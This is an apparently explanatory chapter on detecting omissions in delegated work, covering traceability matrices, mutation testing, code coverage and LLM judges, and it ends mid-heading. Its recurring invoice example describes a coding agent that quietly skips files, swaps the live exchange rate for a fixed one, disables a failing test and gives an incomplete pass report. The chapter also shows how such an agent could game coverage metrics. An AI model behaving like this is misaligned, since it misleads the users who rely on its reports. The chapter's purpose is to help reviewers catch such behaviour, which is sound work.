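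All of these readers were looking for gaps in requirements and had no more authoritative source to check them against. A reviewer who checks an agent's program has the requirements to compare it with, so he should find dropped requirements more easily than these readers found gaps. Their detection rates are a better guide to how many gaps he will notice in the requirements themselves.

The idea that carries over best is a procedure for finding one class of omission. For the invoice program, a checklist might include "Does the program handle errors?", and a reviewer who has seen one error message can answer yes. With a scenario, the reviewer would list every place where the program writes to the database or calls an outside service, and find the code that runs if that step fails. The reviewer would then discover that no code retries the database write.

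### The traceability matrix

A traceability matrix is a table with one row for each requirement. The reviewer fills in which code meets the requirement and which test checks that code. For the invoice import it might look like this:

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Import every invoice in the source folder | `import_folder` | `test_import_invoice` |
| Convert foreign amounts with the live exchange-rate service | `to_euros` | `test_rounding` |
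| Retry failed database writes | | |
| Keep the existing tests passing | (whole program) | Final test run: 88 passed |

The empty third row shows the missing retry, which wasn't visible in the code. A reviewer can find it by looking for blanks, without having to think of failed writes unprompted or know much about databases.

But the import has four omissions, and the matrix shows only one of them. The first row is full because the code for importing a folder exists, even though the agent ran it on only 180 of the 240 files. The second row is full even though `to_euros` multiplies by a fixed rate and the agent has switched off the test beside it. The figure in the last row is true but leaves out the skipped test.

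A filled cell means only that somebody found something to write there. If the agent had written the stub `retry_failed_write`, its name would fill the third row too. The cell for the test might still be blank, which would be a warning, but a test that replaces the retry with a mock could fill that as well. The reviewer can ask more of each entry:

- The code cell counts only if emptying the function makes the test beside it fail, as in the component-library experiment by Ma and colleagues.
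- The test cell counts only if the test ran in the final run, with no skip marker.
- A requirement about a set of items needs a further column for the result, here 180 of 240 files.

Rows also work better when each covers one requirement that can be checked separately. The second requirement combines converting foreign amounts with taking the rate from the live service. If each has its own row, the reviewer has to look specifically for code that uses the live service, and there isn't any. Requirements joined by "and" or "with" are often worth splitting. A row that reads only "handle errors" is too broad, because any error message would satisfy it.

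The matrix can't reveal that the agent skipped a requirement if that requirement has no row, so the rows have to come from the user's request, not from the agent's account of what it built. Filling in the cells is tedious, but a program or another model can do part of it.

### Requirements that nobody stated

No row in the matrix covers duplicated invoices, because the gap is in the company's request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter, using 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request. It can question a simulated client, another model that has the full requirements, and must then build the software with no further help. To pass a task, the software must pass every acceptance test.

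GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67% of tasks passed. For two others, the researchers also tried the tasks without any questions and with the full requirements from the start:

| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the simulated client questions closed 62% of the gap for the first model and 52% for the second. The client is supposed to answer only what the agent asks, so a requirement the agent never asks about can stay hidden. The failures that remain when the agent has the full requirements come from difficulty building the software rather than from not knowing what to build.

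The first column probably overstates the harm done by an ordinary vague request. The hidden details included how the tests would start the program and what form its output should take, and an agent that can't find these out may fail even if it understands the business well. The client was also unusually well informed. A real accounts manager might, when asked about duplicates, say that nobody has decided yet.

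Li and colleagues also asked each agent about the requirements in a separate run that started from the same client conversation. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the agent explained the requirement correctly but the software failed the corresponding test. So even when an agent restates the task perfectly, the user still has to check the work.

In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, many requirements came up only after the first request. On average, 69% of these appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, so the beginning is the best time to ask. Because the rest came up later, somebody has to keep adding rows to the matrix as the work goes on.

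### Finding gaps in the requirements

Modern Analyst's *Revealing Invisible Requirements* recommends putting the requirements into a form where a gap is easier to see than in a long text, such as a diagram in which an arrow is missing. Where several conditions combine, it recommends a decision table, which lists every combination and what should happen in each. Here is one for the currency conversion:

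| Invoice amount | Exchange-rate service | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| In euros | Responds | Store the amount |
| In euros | Doesn't respond | Store the amount |
| In a foreign currency | Responds | Convert at the live rate |
| In a foreign currency | Doesn't respond | |

The company asked for live rates but never considered what should happen when none is available. An agent that reaches this case has to decide for itself, and may well choose the silent fallback described earlier. If the people who made the request see the blank, they can decide whether the program should stop, wait or set the invoice aside.

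The table has no column for whether the invoice is a duplicate, so it won't prompt a reviewer to check. Modern Analyst also suggests keeping a list of areas that projects commonly need, such as error logging, backups, security and reports. If the company adds "repeated records" to its list after this import, the next agent will get the rule in writing.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

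Reviewers will miss something however good their method is. If two people review the same work independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much they missed. Biologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and Regnell and colleagues describe its use in software inspection.

Say the first reviewer finds 8 omissions, the second finds 6, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 4 of the first one's 8, or half. If he is equally good at finding the others, his 6 omissions are half of the total, which must then be 12. In general,

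estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12.

Together the two have seen 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different omissions, so the estimate is that 2 remain.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. It would be 16 if the reviewers had shared 3 findings instead of 4, and 9.6 if they had shared 5. If they had shared none, the formula would require dividing by zero, and they could conclude only that there are probably many more.

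The estimate is also likely to be too low, because it assumes that every omission is equally easy to find. If the work also lacks five things that neither reviewer would ever notice, such as rules the company never wrote down, the first reviewer still finds 8 omissions and the second finds 6, with 4 in common. The estimate stays at 12, but the real total is 17.

Omissions that are merely hard to find cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose there are 20 omissions, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 10 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 9 omissions, 8 easy and 1 hard. The average number found by both is 6.5, made up of 6.4 easy ones (10 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.1 hard ones (10 × 0.1 × 0.1). The formula gives 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12.5, when the true number is 20. The estimate is too low because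 the reviewers' findings overlap mostly on the easy omissions, while the formula is based on the idea that a large overlap means they have found nearly everything.

Dividing the work between two reviewers, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If one follows a scenario for failed writes and the other a scenario for missing data, they will share few findings even when they have found almost everything. False alarms also raise the estimate, because both reviewers are unlikely to report the same one. A team that wants an estimate should therefore give both reviewers the same instructions, remove false alarms first, and compare the two lists as they stood before anyone discussed them.

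For omissions, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 12 omissions when 10 have been found is a good reason to look for more, but finding two more doesn't show that none are left.

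## What code coverage and mutation testing can reveal

A traceability matrix can have a test beside every requirement even if some of those tests would pass whatever the program did. Two automatic methods help find such tests. Code coverage measures the share of the code that runs during the tests. Mutation testing deliberately breaks the program in many small ways and counts how often the tests fail. Both can expose weak tests and functions that do nothing useful, but both start from the code that exists, so neither can reveal code the agent never wrote.

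### Line coverage and branch coverage

The two commonest kinds of code coverage are

line coverage = lines that the tests run ÷ all lines that can run

branch coverage = branches that the tests take ÷ all branches.

Comments and blank lines don't count. A branch is one path out of a decision, so an "if" statement has two, one taken when its condition is true and one when it is false.

Here is a version of the currency conversion that rounds correctly, but silently falls back on a fixed rate when the exchange-rate service supplies none:

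```python
def to_euros(amount, rate):
    if rate is None:
        rate = 0.9137
    return round(amount * rate, 2)
```

The body has three lines and two branches. A test that calls `to_euros(10.00, None)` runs all three lines, so line coverage is 100%. The condition is never false, though, so branch coverage is only 50%. Adding a call with a real rate takes the other branch:

```python
def test_to_euros():
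    assert isinstance(to_euros(10.00, 0.92), float)
    assert isinstance(to_euros(10.00, None), float)
```

Both figures are now 100%, but the assertions check only that the function returns a decimal number. The test would pass if every invoice came to 0.0 euros. Both figures would stay at 100% even if someone deleted the assertions and kept the two calls.

A line that no test runs is more informative. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, discuss a security fault in Apple's iOS caused by a duplicated line that jumps to the end of a function. The duplicate made the program skip a check on the server's identity every time. No test could have run that check, so a line coverage report would have marked it as never run. Groce and colleagues doubt that this would have been enough to expose the fault, because the developers might have assumed the case was just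 hard to test.

### How well code coverage predicts fault detection

A test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs, so tests with higher code coverage should detect more faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether they do, using five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' tests, in fixed sizes such as 3, 10, 30 and 100, and recorded each set's code coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

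They compared the two with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When they ignored the size of the test sets, tau for line coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95. But a larger set runs more code and detects more mutants. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. It was still between 0.46 and 0.85 for the program Apache POI, but fell to about zero for another, Joda Time.

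Inozemtseva and Holmes also repeated the analysis counting only mutants in code that the tests had run, which comes closer to measuring whether the tests check what they run. Among test sets of the same size, the correlations between coverage and this measure were generally low. For HSQLDB, a database program, tau was −0.35 even before they fixed the size, so test sets that ran more code tended to detect a smaller share of the mutants in it. Branch coverage and a stricter coverage measure did no better than line coverage.

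Holmes later co-wrote a reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that fixing the number of tests gives misleading results. Developers don't set out to write exactly 30 tests, and one test may contain a single assertion or many. The number of tests and the code coverage also rise together, so holding one constant weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, regardless of which one actually improves fault detection.

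Chen and colleagues built sets of tests for programs with 231 known real faults. They added a test to some sets only if it ran new code, and to others only if it detected a new mutant. At equal numbers of tests, choosing by code coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants, and both beat choosing at random. Code coverage stopped being useful sooner because there was no new code left to run. Switching to mutants at that point gave the best results.

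Groce and colleagues object that random subsets of one collection of tests differ only by luck, and nobody needs to choose between them. Their data covered sets of tests for Mozilla's JavaScript engine, some made by an automatic test generator and others by an improved version of it. Across all the sets, branch coverage correlated modestly with the number of real faults found (0.31 and 0.36 for two releases of the engine). When they separated the sets by generator, the correlation disappeared in three of the four groups. Code coverage could distinguish the better generator from the worse one, but it was little help in ranking sets made by the same generator.

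A reviewer usually has one program and one set of tests, with nothing to rank them against, so the list of lines that no test runs is more useful than the coverage percentage. But that list still misses a lot. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 480 tests that developers had added or strengthened to expose a real fault. Of these, 258 (54%) did not raise line coverage, because other tests already ran the same lines without detecting the fault.

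### Mutation testing step by step

A mutation testing tool does the following:

1. It runs the tests on the original program, where they should all pass.
2. It makes a copy of the program with one small change, such as division in place of multiplication. This copy is a mutant.
3. It runs the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have detected the mutant. If all of them pass, the mutant has survived.
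4. It returns to the original program and repeats steps 2 and 3 with a different change.

Some changes make no difference to what the program does, so no test could ever detect them. Testers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out of the score:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

Here are six mutants of the conversion function, with the results of the two calls in its test. The original returns 9.2 and 9.14.

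| Change | Result with a rate of 0.92 | Result with no rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the rate instead of multiplying | 10.87 | 10.94 | Survives |
| Replace 0.9137 with 0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | Survives |
| Round to 0 decimal places instead of 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Survives |
| Replace `is None` with `is not None` | 9.14 | Crash | Detected |
| Delete the line `rate = 0.9137` | 9.2 | Crash | Detected |
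| Replace `is None` with `== None` | 9.2 | 9.14 | Equivalent |

The test detects only the two mutants that crash, so its score is 2 ÷ (6 − 1), or 40%. Each surviving mutant shows a reviewer a specific mistake that the test would miss, which is more useful than the score. Mutants can also show that an agent has loosened an existing test, because some mutants that the old version detected will survive the new one.

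Suppose the agent now replaces the assertions with ones that require 9.2 and 9.14. All five mutants fail the tests, and the score rises to 100%. But the company asked for live exchange rates, and the second assertion requires the fixed rate. The mutation score compares the tests with the program. Neither is an independent record of what the company wanted, so the score can be perfect even when the program uses stand-in data.

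### Equivalent mutants and running cost

The last mutant in the table is equivalent because `is None` and `== None` give the same answer for any number. Somebody has to establish this by reading the code, because no program can decide equivalence in every case. If nobody does, the mutant counts as a survivor, and even a perfect set of tests scores only 5/6, or 83%.

Inozemtseva and Holmes had too many mutants to read, so they treated every mutant that the developers' full set of tests missed as equivalent. This removed 35% of the mutants in one program and 0.4% in another. Better tests would probably have detected some of the removed mutants. Mutation scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies handled equivalent mutants the same way.

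Running time is the other main drawback, since every mutant needs its own test run. Joda Time, one of the smaller programs in the study, had 9,552 mutants. If its tests took ten seconds, running them all on every mutant would take more than 26 hours. A tool can save time by running only the tests that reach the mutated line, and by mutating only the lines the agent wrote or edited.

Checking code coverage first also saves effort, since a mutant in a line that no test runs will always survive. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, the best approach was to use code coverage first and then mutants, which they note resembles Google's approach. They add that Google chose its approach for practicality and efficiency, so the experiment is separate evidence that it also detects faults well.

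### Emptying whole functions

The only change extreme mutation testing makes is to remove everything a function does. Ma and colleagues did this by hand to find unused parts of a component library, and a tool can do it to every function in a program. If the tests run a function but none fails after the tool empties it, the function is "pseudo-tested", a term Niedermayr and colleagues introduced in 2016.

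*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a list that keeps a version number. Adding an item calls a method (a function that belongs to an object) that increases the number by one. The test adds an item and checks that the list's length is 1. This runs the version method, but the test doesn't check the version number, so it would pass even if the method did nothing.

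The Descartes tool works on Java programs. If a method returns nothing, the tool deletes the code inside it. If a method returns a value, the tool tries fixed values in place of the real result, such as true and false, 0 and 1, or an empty string and "A". It reports the method as pseudo-tested only if every test passes with each of these values.

For a function that returns a decimal number, Descartes tries returning 0.0 and 0.1. The weak test of the currency conversion passes with both, so the function would count as pseudo-tested. If the assertions required a result above zero, 0.0 would fail and the function would no longer count as pseudo-tested, although the mutant that divides by the rate would still survive. *Descartes* (2018), which presents the tool, includes a similar real method whose tests detected every extreme mutant but missed some ordinary ones. Extreme mutation is less precise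 than ordinary mutation but needs far fewer mutants.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined more than 28,000 methods in 21 open-source projects and found pseudo-tested methods in every project. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites another study, of 19 open-source projects, in which a median of 10.1% of methods were pseudo-tested.

The problem can be worse with system tests, which run a large part of an application at once. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?*, a software vendor's article, reports bug discovery rates as low as 28.5% for these tests, although in some applications they did about as well as tests of single functions. An agent that runs its program from start to finish and checks only that it doesn't crash has written the weakest kind of system test. For the invoice import, such a test would run nearly every line without checking whether the invoices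 were imported correctly.

### Finding hollow code

When the tests still pass after a function's body is removed, a reviewer has to read the function to find out whether the fault lies in it or in its tests. Suppose the agent wrote a function that should retry a write but only logs the message "trying again". If the tests run the function but never check the log, they will still pass when its body is removed, and mutation testing will flag it. A reviewer who reads the function will see that it never retries the write.

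Many entries on such a list are harmless. Developers from three projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with Vera-Pérez and colleagues, and thought only 30 were worth the time to improve their tests. But these were mature projects, where somebody had presumably written each method for a reason. A reviewer can't assume that about code an agent just wrote, and should probably inspect more of the functions than those developers would.

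The list may leave out the emptiest functions. To avoid false alarms, Vera-Pérez and colleagues excluded methods that were already empty or that just return a fixed value. This makes sense for studying tests, since emptying an empty method changes nothing. But it also excludes a `retry_failed_write` with no body and the HTML validator that always returned true. The reviewer needs a separate pattern search to find these.

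### Using mutants to judge agents' tests

Ning and colleagues used mutants to measure how well agents' mocks and mock assertions expose faulty calls to other components. They compared their three coding agents with six language models working without an agent's tools. The agents' Java tests were much more likely to run and pass, but overall the agents' tests were no better at detecting faults. When given more time, agents produced somewhat more tests that ran, but their mocks behaved no more like those in the reference tests.

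A passing test run gives an agent nothing to fix, but a list of surviving mutants would show it where its tests are too weak. The agent might then copy whatever the program currently returns into its assertions, as with the 9.14 in the currency conversion, so somebody still has to compare the expected values with the requirements.

### Code that nobody wrote

The agent in the invoice import never wrote the retry. Its function for saving an invoice could be as short as this:

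```python
def save_invoice(db, invoice):
    db.write(invoice)
```

Suppose an agent is asked for a function that writes an invoice to a database and retries if the write fails, but it leaves out the retry and produces a single line that writes the invoice. A reasonable test gives the function a mock database that accepts the write, then checks that the function wrote the invoice. The test runs the only line, so line coverage is 100%. A mutant without that line fails the test, so the mutation score is also 100%. Neither measure can reveal the missing retry, because both apply only to code that exists.

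Now suppose the agent adds a single retry but doesn't change the test:

```python
def save_invoice(db, invoice):
    try:
        db.write(invoice)
    except WriteError:
        db.write(invoice)
```

Writes to the mock database never fail, so the test runs only two of the four lines in the body, and line coverage falls from 100% to 50%. If the tool makes one mutant by deleting the first write and another by deleting the second, the test detects only the first deletion, so the mutation score also falls from 100% to 50%. The retry improves the program, but if a grader rewarded either percentage, an agent could score better by leaving it out than by writing it without a test.

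A test that exposes the missing retry must be written from the requirement. It could use a mock database that rejects the first write and accepts the second, then assert that the invoice is in the database. The function without the retry fails this test, but neither a code coverage report nor a list of surviving mutants would prompt anyone to write the test.

Groce and colleagues describe a famous omission of this kind, the Heartbleed fault in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. One function replied to a message by sending its contents back. It took the length of those contents from the message itself and never compared it with the amount of data that had arrived. An attacker could overstate the length, and the function would also send back whatever lay next to the message in memory, possibly including passwords and private keys.

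Tests could run every line of that function without exposing the fault. Groce and colleagues also examined the mutants that a widely used tool for C produced from the code, and none seemed to correspond to detecting the invalid read. They acknowledge that a more unusual mutant might have, but they think a tool that made enough mutants to include it would leave too many surviving mutants for anyone to read.

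### Real faults that mutants don't represent

Just and colleagues tested more generally whether mutants resemble real faults. They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, along with the tests that exposed them, and made 230,000 mutants. For 262 of the faults (73%), a test that exposed the fault also detected at least one mutant that the other tests had missed. In four of the five programs, the mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults more closely than line coverage did.

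The remaining 95 faults had no matching mutant. For 32 of these, Just and colleagues thought a better tool could produce one. Several of the 32 were small omissions, such as a missing argument or a missing call to a function that makes text safe to put on a web page. For the other 63, they saw no practical way to make a suitable mutant. To fix 37 of those, the developers had to change or rewrite the algorithm, and to fix 7 they had to delete unnecessary code.

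The 73% is a good reason to use mutants for judging tests, but it doesn't mean that mutants can reveal 73% of omissions. Just and colleagues made their mutants from the repaired programs. If the original fault was a missing line, a tool could recreate it by deleting that line from the repaired program. A reviewer with an agent's unfinished program has no repaired version to start from. For example, one of the repairs in the study added a missing `return false`. Most mutation tools don't delete lines of that kind. One that did could have recreated the fault from the repaired code, but would have found nothing to delete in the original.

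## Language models as checkers of missing work

Comparing a finished program with the original request is slow for a person, so one option is to ask a second language model what the agent left out. Models often do badly on such an open question, but they do better with a list of what should be there and a separate question about each item. Even with this method, they missed most omissions in the main study of it.

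### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests nearly the simplest form of the problem. A model receives an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. The texts are poems, sequences of numbers, and code changes from pull requests. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two texts line by line.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models, with an average F1 score of 71.2%. No model scored above 40.0% on the code changes. Letting two of the models reason before answering raised their scores by only 7.9%, although the reasoning was usually longer than the texts.

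The researchers also gave three of the models texts with lines added from Harry Potter instead of lines removed. On the poems, all three had F1 scores of about 99.5% for finding the added lines, but 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% for finding missing ones. On the code changes, they scored at least 86.2% on added lines and at most 35.7% on missing ones. The comparison probably exaggerates how much harder missing lines are to find, because a line of Harry Potter looks out of place in a code change even to a reader who has never seen the original.

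Models did better when a placeholder reading "missing line" marked each gap. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text while it processes one part. Unlike an extra line, a removed line leaves nothing in the shortened copy for the model to attend to. The placeholders fit this hypothesis, but they also mark where to look, which would help under almost any explanation. They aren't a practical remedy, since anyone who could place them correctly would already know what was missing.

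There appear to be no published AbsenceBench scores for models released in 2026, so current models may do much better. AbsenceBench is easier than checking an agent's work in one respect, because the model has a complete original to compare with. A company that delegates an invoice import has a list of requirements but no finished program to compare the agent's work with.

### Eight ways to judge a clinical note

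Fox and colleagues studied a case closer to delegated work: the AI tools some doctors use to write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The usual automatic check is a second model, called a judge, that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. The transcript establishes what the note should contain, but the judge has no complete note to compare the AI's note with.

To measure this, the researchers needed notes with a known gap. They first considered using clinicians' notes from two public collections as the standard, but all 98 they audited differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. So they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and made copies with one planted error each, which produced 500 pairs of a complete note and a faulty copy. The copy lacks a fact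 in 298 pairs and has something added or altered in the other 202.

Their eight judges covered every combination of three choices:

- check only that the transcript supports the note, or also that nothing important is missing;
- answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10;
- ask the model once, or ask it eight times and combine the answers.

The main measure compares the judge's verdicts on the two notes in a pair:

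paired discrimination = share of pairs where the faulty note scored lower + half the share of ties.

A judge that guesses gets 0.5. One of the eight judges scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Each tie counts as half, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

On added or altered content, the eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. In real use, the judge sees one note without its complete twin, so the researchers also counted how often each judge raised an alarm about a single note. Here are three of the eight:

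| Judge | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Alarms on notes with an omission | Alarms on complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judge in the middle row seems to catch many omissions, but it also flags nearly a third of complete notes. Asking the judges about completeness mostly made them more likely to flag any note, complete or not.

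### Remedies that did not work

One judge's prompt contained the sentence "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1%, but that version still scored close to chance on paired discrimination (0.556). Asking eight times instead of once added an average of 0.036. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better, was also tried. Its rewrite of the best judge's prompt gained 0.004 on consultations that GEPA had not used, far less than the variation between repeated runs.

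These judges had to answer without reasoning first, which saves compute but may make them less accurate. On a smaller set of notes, reasoning raised an ordinary judge's paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. The choice of model also matters. An ordinary judge using a Gemini model flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and no more than 3.6% of complete ones. It still found added or altered content much more easily than omissions, but its result is a reason not to assume that every judge would fail as the main eight did.

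### List first, then verify

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing "Is anything missing?" with many small questions about what is present. Their pipeline works like this:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes facts that are duplicated or that the transcript doesn't support, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the rest.
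3. A model checks the note for each fact and answers whether it is there in full, in part or not at all.
4. A model looks again for every fact that seemed to be absent.
5. If any fact graded critical is still absent, the pipeline raises an alarm and names it.

The model that makes the list never sees the note, so a gap in the note can't influence the list.

The same procedure also works as a single prompt. GEPA generated a prompt telling the judge to list the facts and then check each one, but it had little effect until the researchers let the judge reason before answering. They then flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

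| Method | Notes with an omission detected | False alarms on complete notes | Critical omissions detected | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% | A score below 10 |

The single prompt costs roughly a tenth as much per note, but its user still has to find the omission.

Both methods are more useful for finding some omissions than for showing that there are none. Suppose 30 of 100 notes have an omission. The pipeline would flag roughly 7 of those 30 and 2 of the other 70, so most of the flagged notes would have an omission. But about 23 of the 91 notes that passed would still have one, so passing would lower a note's chance of having an omission only from 30% to about 25%, or to about 22% with the single prompt.

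Getting a separate answer for each fact seems to matter more than supplying the list. On the smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list but asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, while a simpler version of the pipeline that answered separately for each fact reached 0.786. Averaging those answers into one score loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts, applied to the same answers, caught 20.6%.

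The pipeline is worse than ordinary judges at finding added or altered content, since an invented statement doesn't make any listed fact disappear. Its paired score on these commission errors was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt, so its users also need a separate check for them.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its main place in the note but still appears in full elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's conclusions. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught 4, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

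In about 90% of these cases, the surviving statement is under a different heading, so a doctor who reads only the examination section won't see it, even though the note as a whole arguably omits nothing. The researchers suggest checking each section separately.

An agent's work could mislead a checker in a similar way. If a comment in the invoice program reads "retries failed writes" but no code retries them, a model that looks for any sign of a retry may report that the requirement is met. The checking question therefore has to be whether the program contains code that retries failed writes.

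### How far to trust these results

The researchers work for Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline themselves. They disclose this and have released the note pairs, the judgements on them and the prompts, so others can repeat the tests.

The pipeline resembles the method used to build the test, since both list facts from the transcript, and this could give it an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers tried a deliberately crude per-fact checker with different prompts and another model making the list, and it scored about as well on paired omissions. One of the paper's authors, a physician, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time without knowing which verdict was whose.

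The alarm thresholds no longer worked on 261 notes from commercial products. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of notes with no verified fault. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Real notes leave out more than the test notes do, so some of the alarms about notes with no verified fault may have been right. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of notes with no verified fault. Users of such a checker therefore have to calibrate it on their own material.

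### Checking the invoice import

The company could use the same method with its written request in place of the transcript. The model that lists the requirements should not see the program or the agent's work report. The checking model then gets one question per requirement, worded so that the answer includes something a person can verify:

| Requirement | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
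| Import every invoice in the source folder | Which file names have no entry in the database? | 60 names |
| Convert foreign amounts at the live rate | Which line gets the rate from the service? | None |
| Retry failed database writes | Which line repeats a write after it fails? | None |
| Keep the existing tests passing | Which of the old tests did not run? | The rounding test |

An incomplete program could easily satisfy a question such as "Does the program convert currencies?" The questions about file names and old tests require material outside the program, and a short script can answer them more reliably than a model can. The model can then check the code for the live rate and the retry.

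The severity of an omission may matter less in delegated tasks than in medicine. When the pipeline also flagged less serious missing facts, it detected 59.0% of notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7% of complete ones, because a good note leaves out minor details. A user who writes down a requirement normally wants all of it, so the company can send the work back if any item is missing.

### Can a model write the list?

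The method can't detect omissions of anything that isn't on the list. The clinical pipeline's list-making step recovered 646 of 650 facts in a test on consultations whose human writers had recorded the facts themselves, but the researchers had already discarded three of the 30 lists for failing an automatic check.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found more trouble with a simpler task. They showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either listed every word that fitted or judged each word separately. These are the F1 scores:

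| Model | Reasoning | Listing the words | Judging each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 67.3% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | On | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 88.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 96.4% | 99.9% |

With reasoning on, a model can apply the rule to each word before it answers, and nearly all of the gap disappears. A request for software contains no such simple rule. When the same models wrote tests from a description of a function, reasoning considerably improved Opus 4.8's tests but not GPT-5.1's. Without reasoning, Opus 4.8's tests accepted only 44% of correct programs, and GPT-5.1's only 36%. Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to wrong expected results and invented requirements, so a list written by a model may include false items as well as omit real ones.

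Asking another model to review the finished list won't reliably fix the gaps. In one experiment, reviewing models flagged lists with an extra word 30 percentage points more often than correct lists. For lists with a missing word, the difference was 9 points, small enough to be chance. This is a reason for the user to compare the list with the request before the checking starts, which takes far less time than reading the program.

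### Reviewing software designs

The best evidence from software concerns design documents, which describe a program before anyone writes it. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine faults in each of 47 public design documents. Three were omissions of decisions made in the drafting conversation, three contradicted that conversation, and three were visible in the document itself. A model had scripted the conversations for the experiment. A Claude Opus model reviewed each document in a new session, either with or without the conversation.

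| Planted fault | Found with the conversation | Found with the document alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed decision left out | 94.8% | 62.4% |
| Contradicts the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| Visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% |

The 0.2% is low by design because Farrag kept only contradictions that models had failed to find without the conversation. The figures for omitted decisions are more informative. A reviewer can sometimes guess that something is missing. For example, if a design calls for event logging but omits the decision to turn off disk writes during tests, a careful reviewer may ask how the tests avoid writing to the disk. Many other omissions left no such clue, and the reviewer needed the conversation to find them.

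Google's review tool, which uses several agents in stages, found 53.9% of the omitted decisions when given only the document, and took five times as long as the single reviewer. A team that wants to find omissions would probably gain more by giving one reviewer the conversation than by adding reviewers who haven't seen it.

These detection rates are much higher than those for clinical notes, even though the reviewer was given an open request and no list. But the tests differ in ways that favour the design reviewer. Its prompt named the kinds of fault to look for, the conversation stated each decision explicitly, and it could report any number of problems. Without the conversation, it reported an average of 23 per document, about 18 of which matched no planted fault. Some of those may have been real problems, but nobody checked. The experiment also included no intact documents, so there is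 no false-alarm rate to compare with the 2.7% and 6.2% for clinical notes. Models, not people, matched the reports to the planted faults.

*VADE* (2026) is another partial exception to models' difficulty with detecting omissions. A model examined written analyses and their evidence for defects that a second worker had already exposed by redoing the analysis. It missed 32% of the defects entirely, but it found most cases where the analysis lacked evidence. It had more trouble when an analysis was consistent but the evidence also supported a different answer.

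### Item-by-item judges of agents' work

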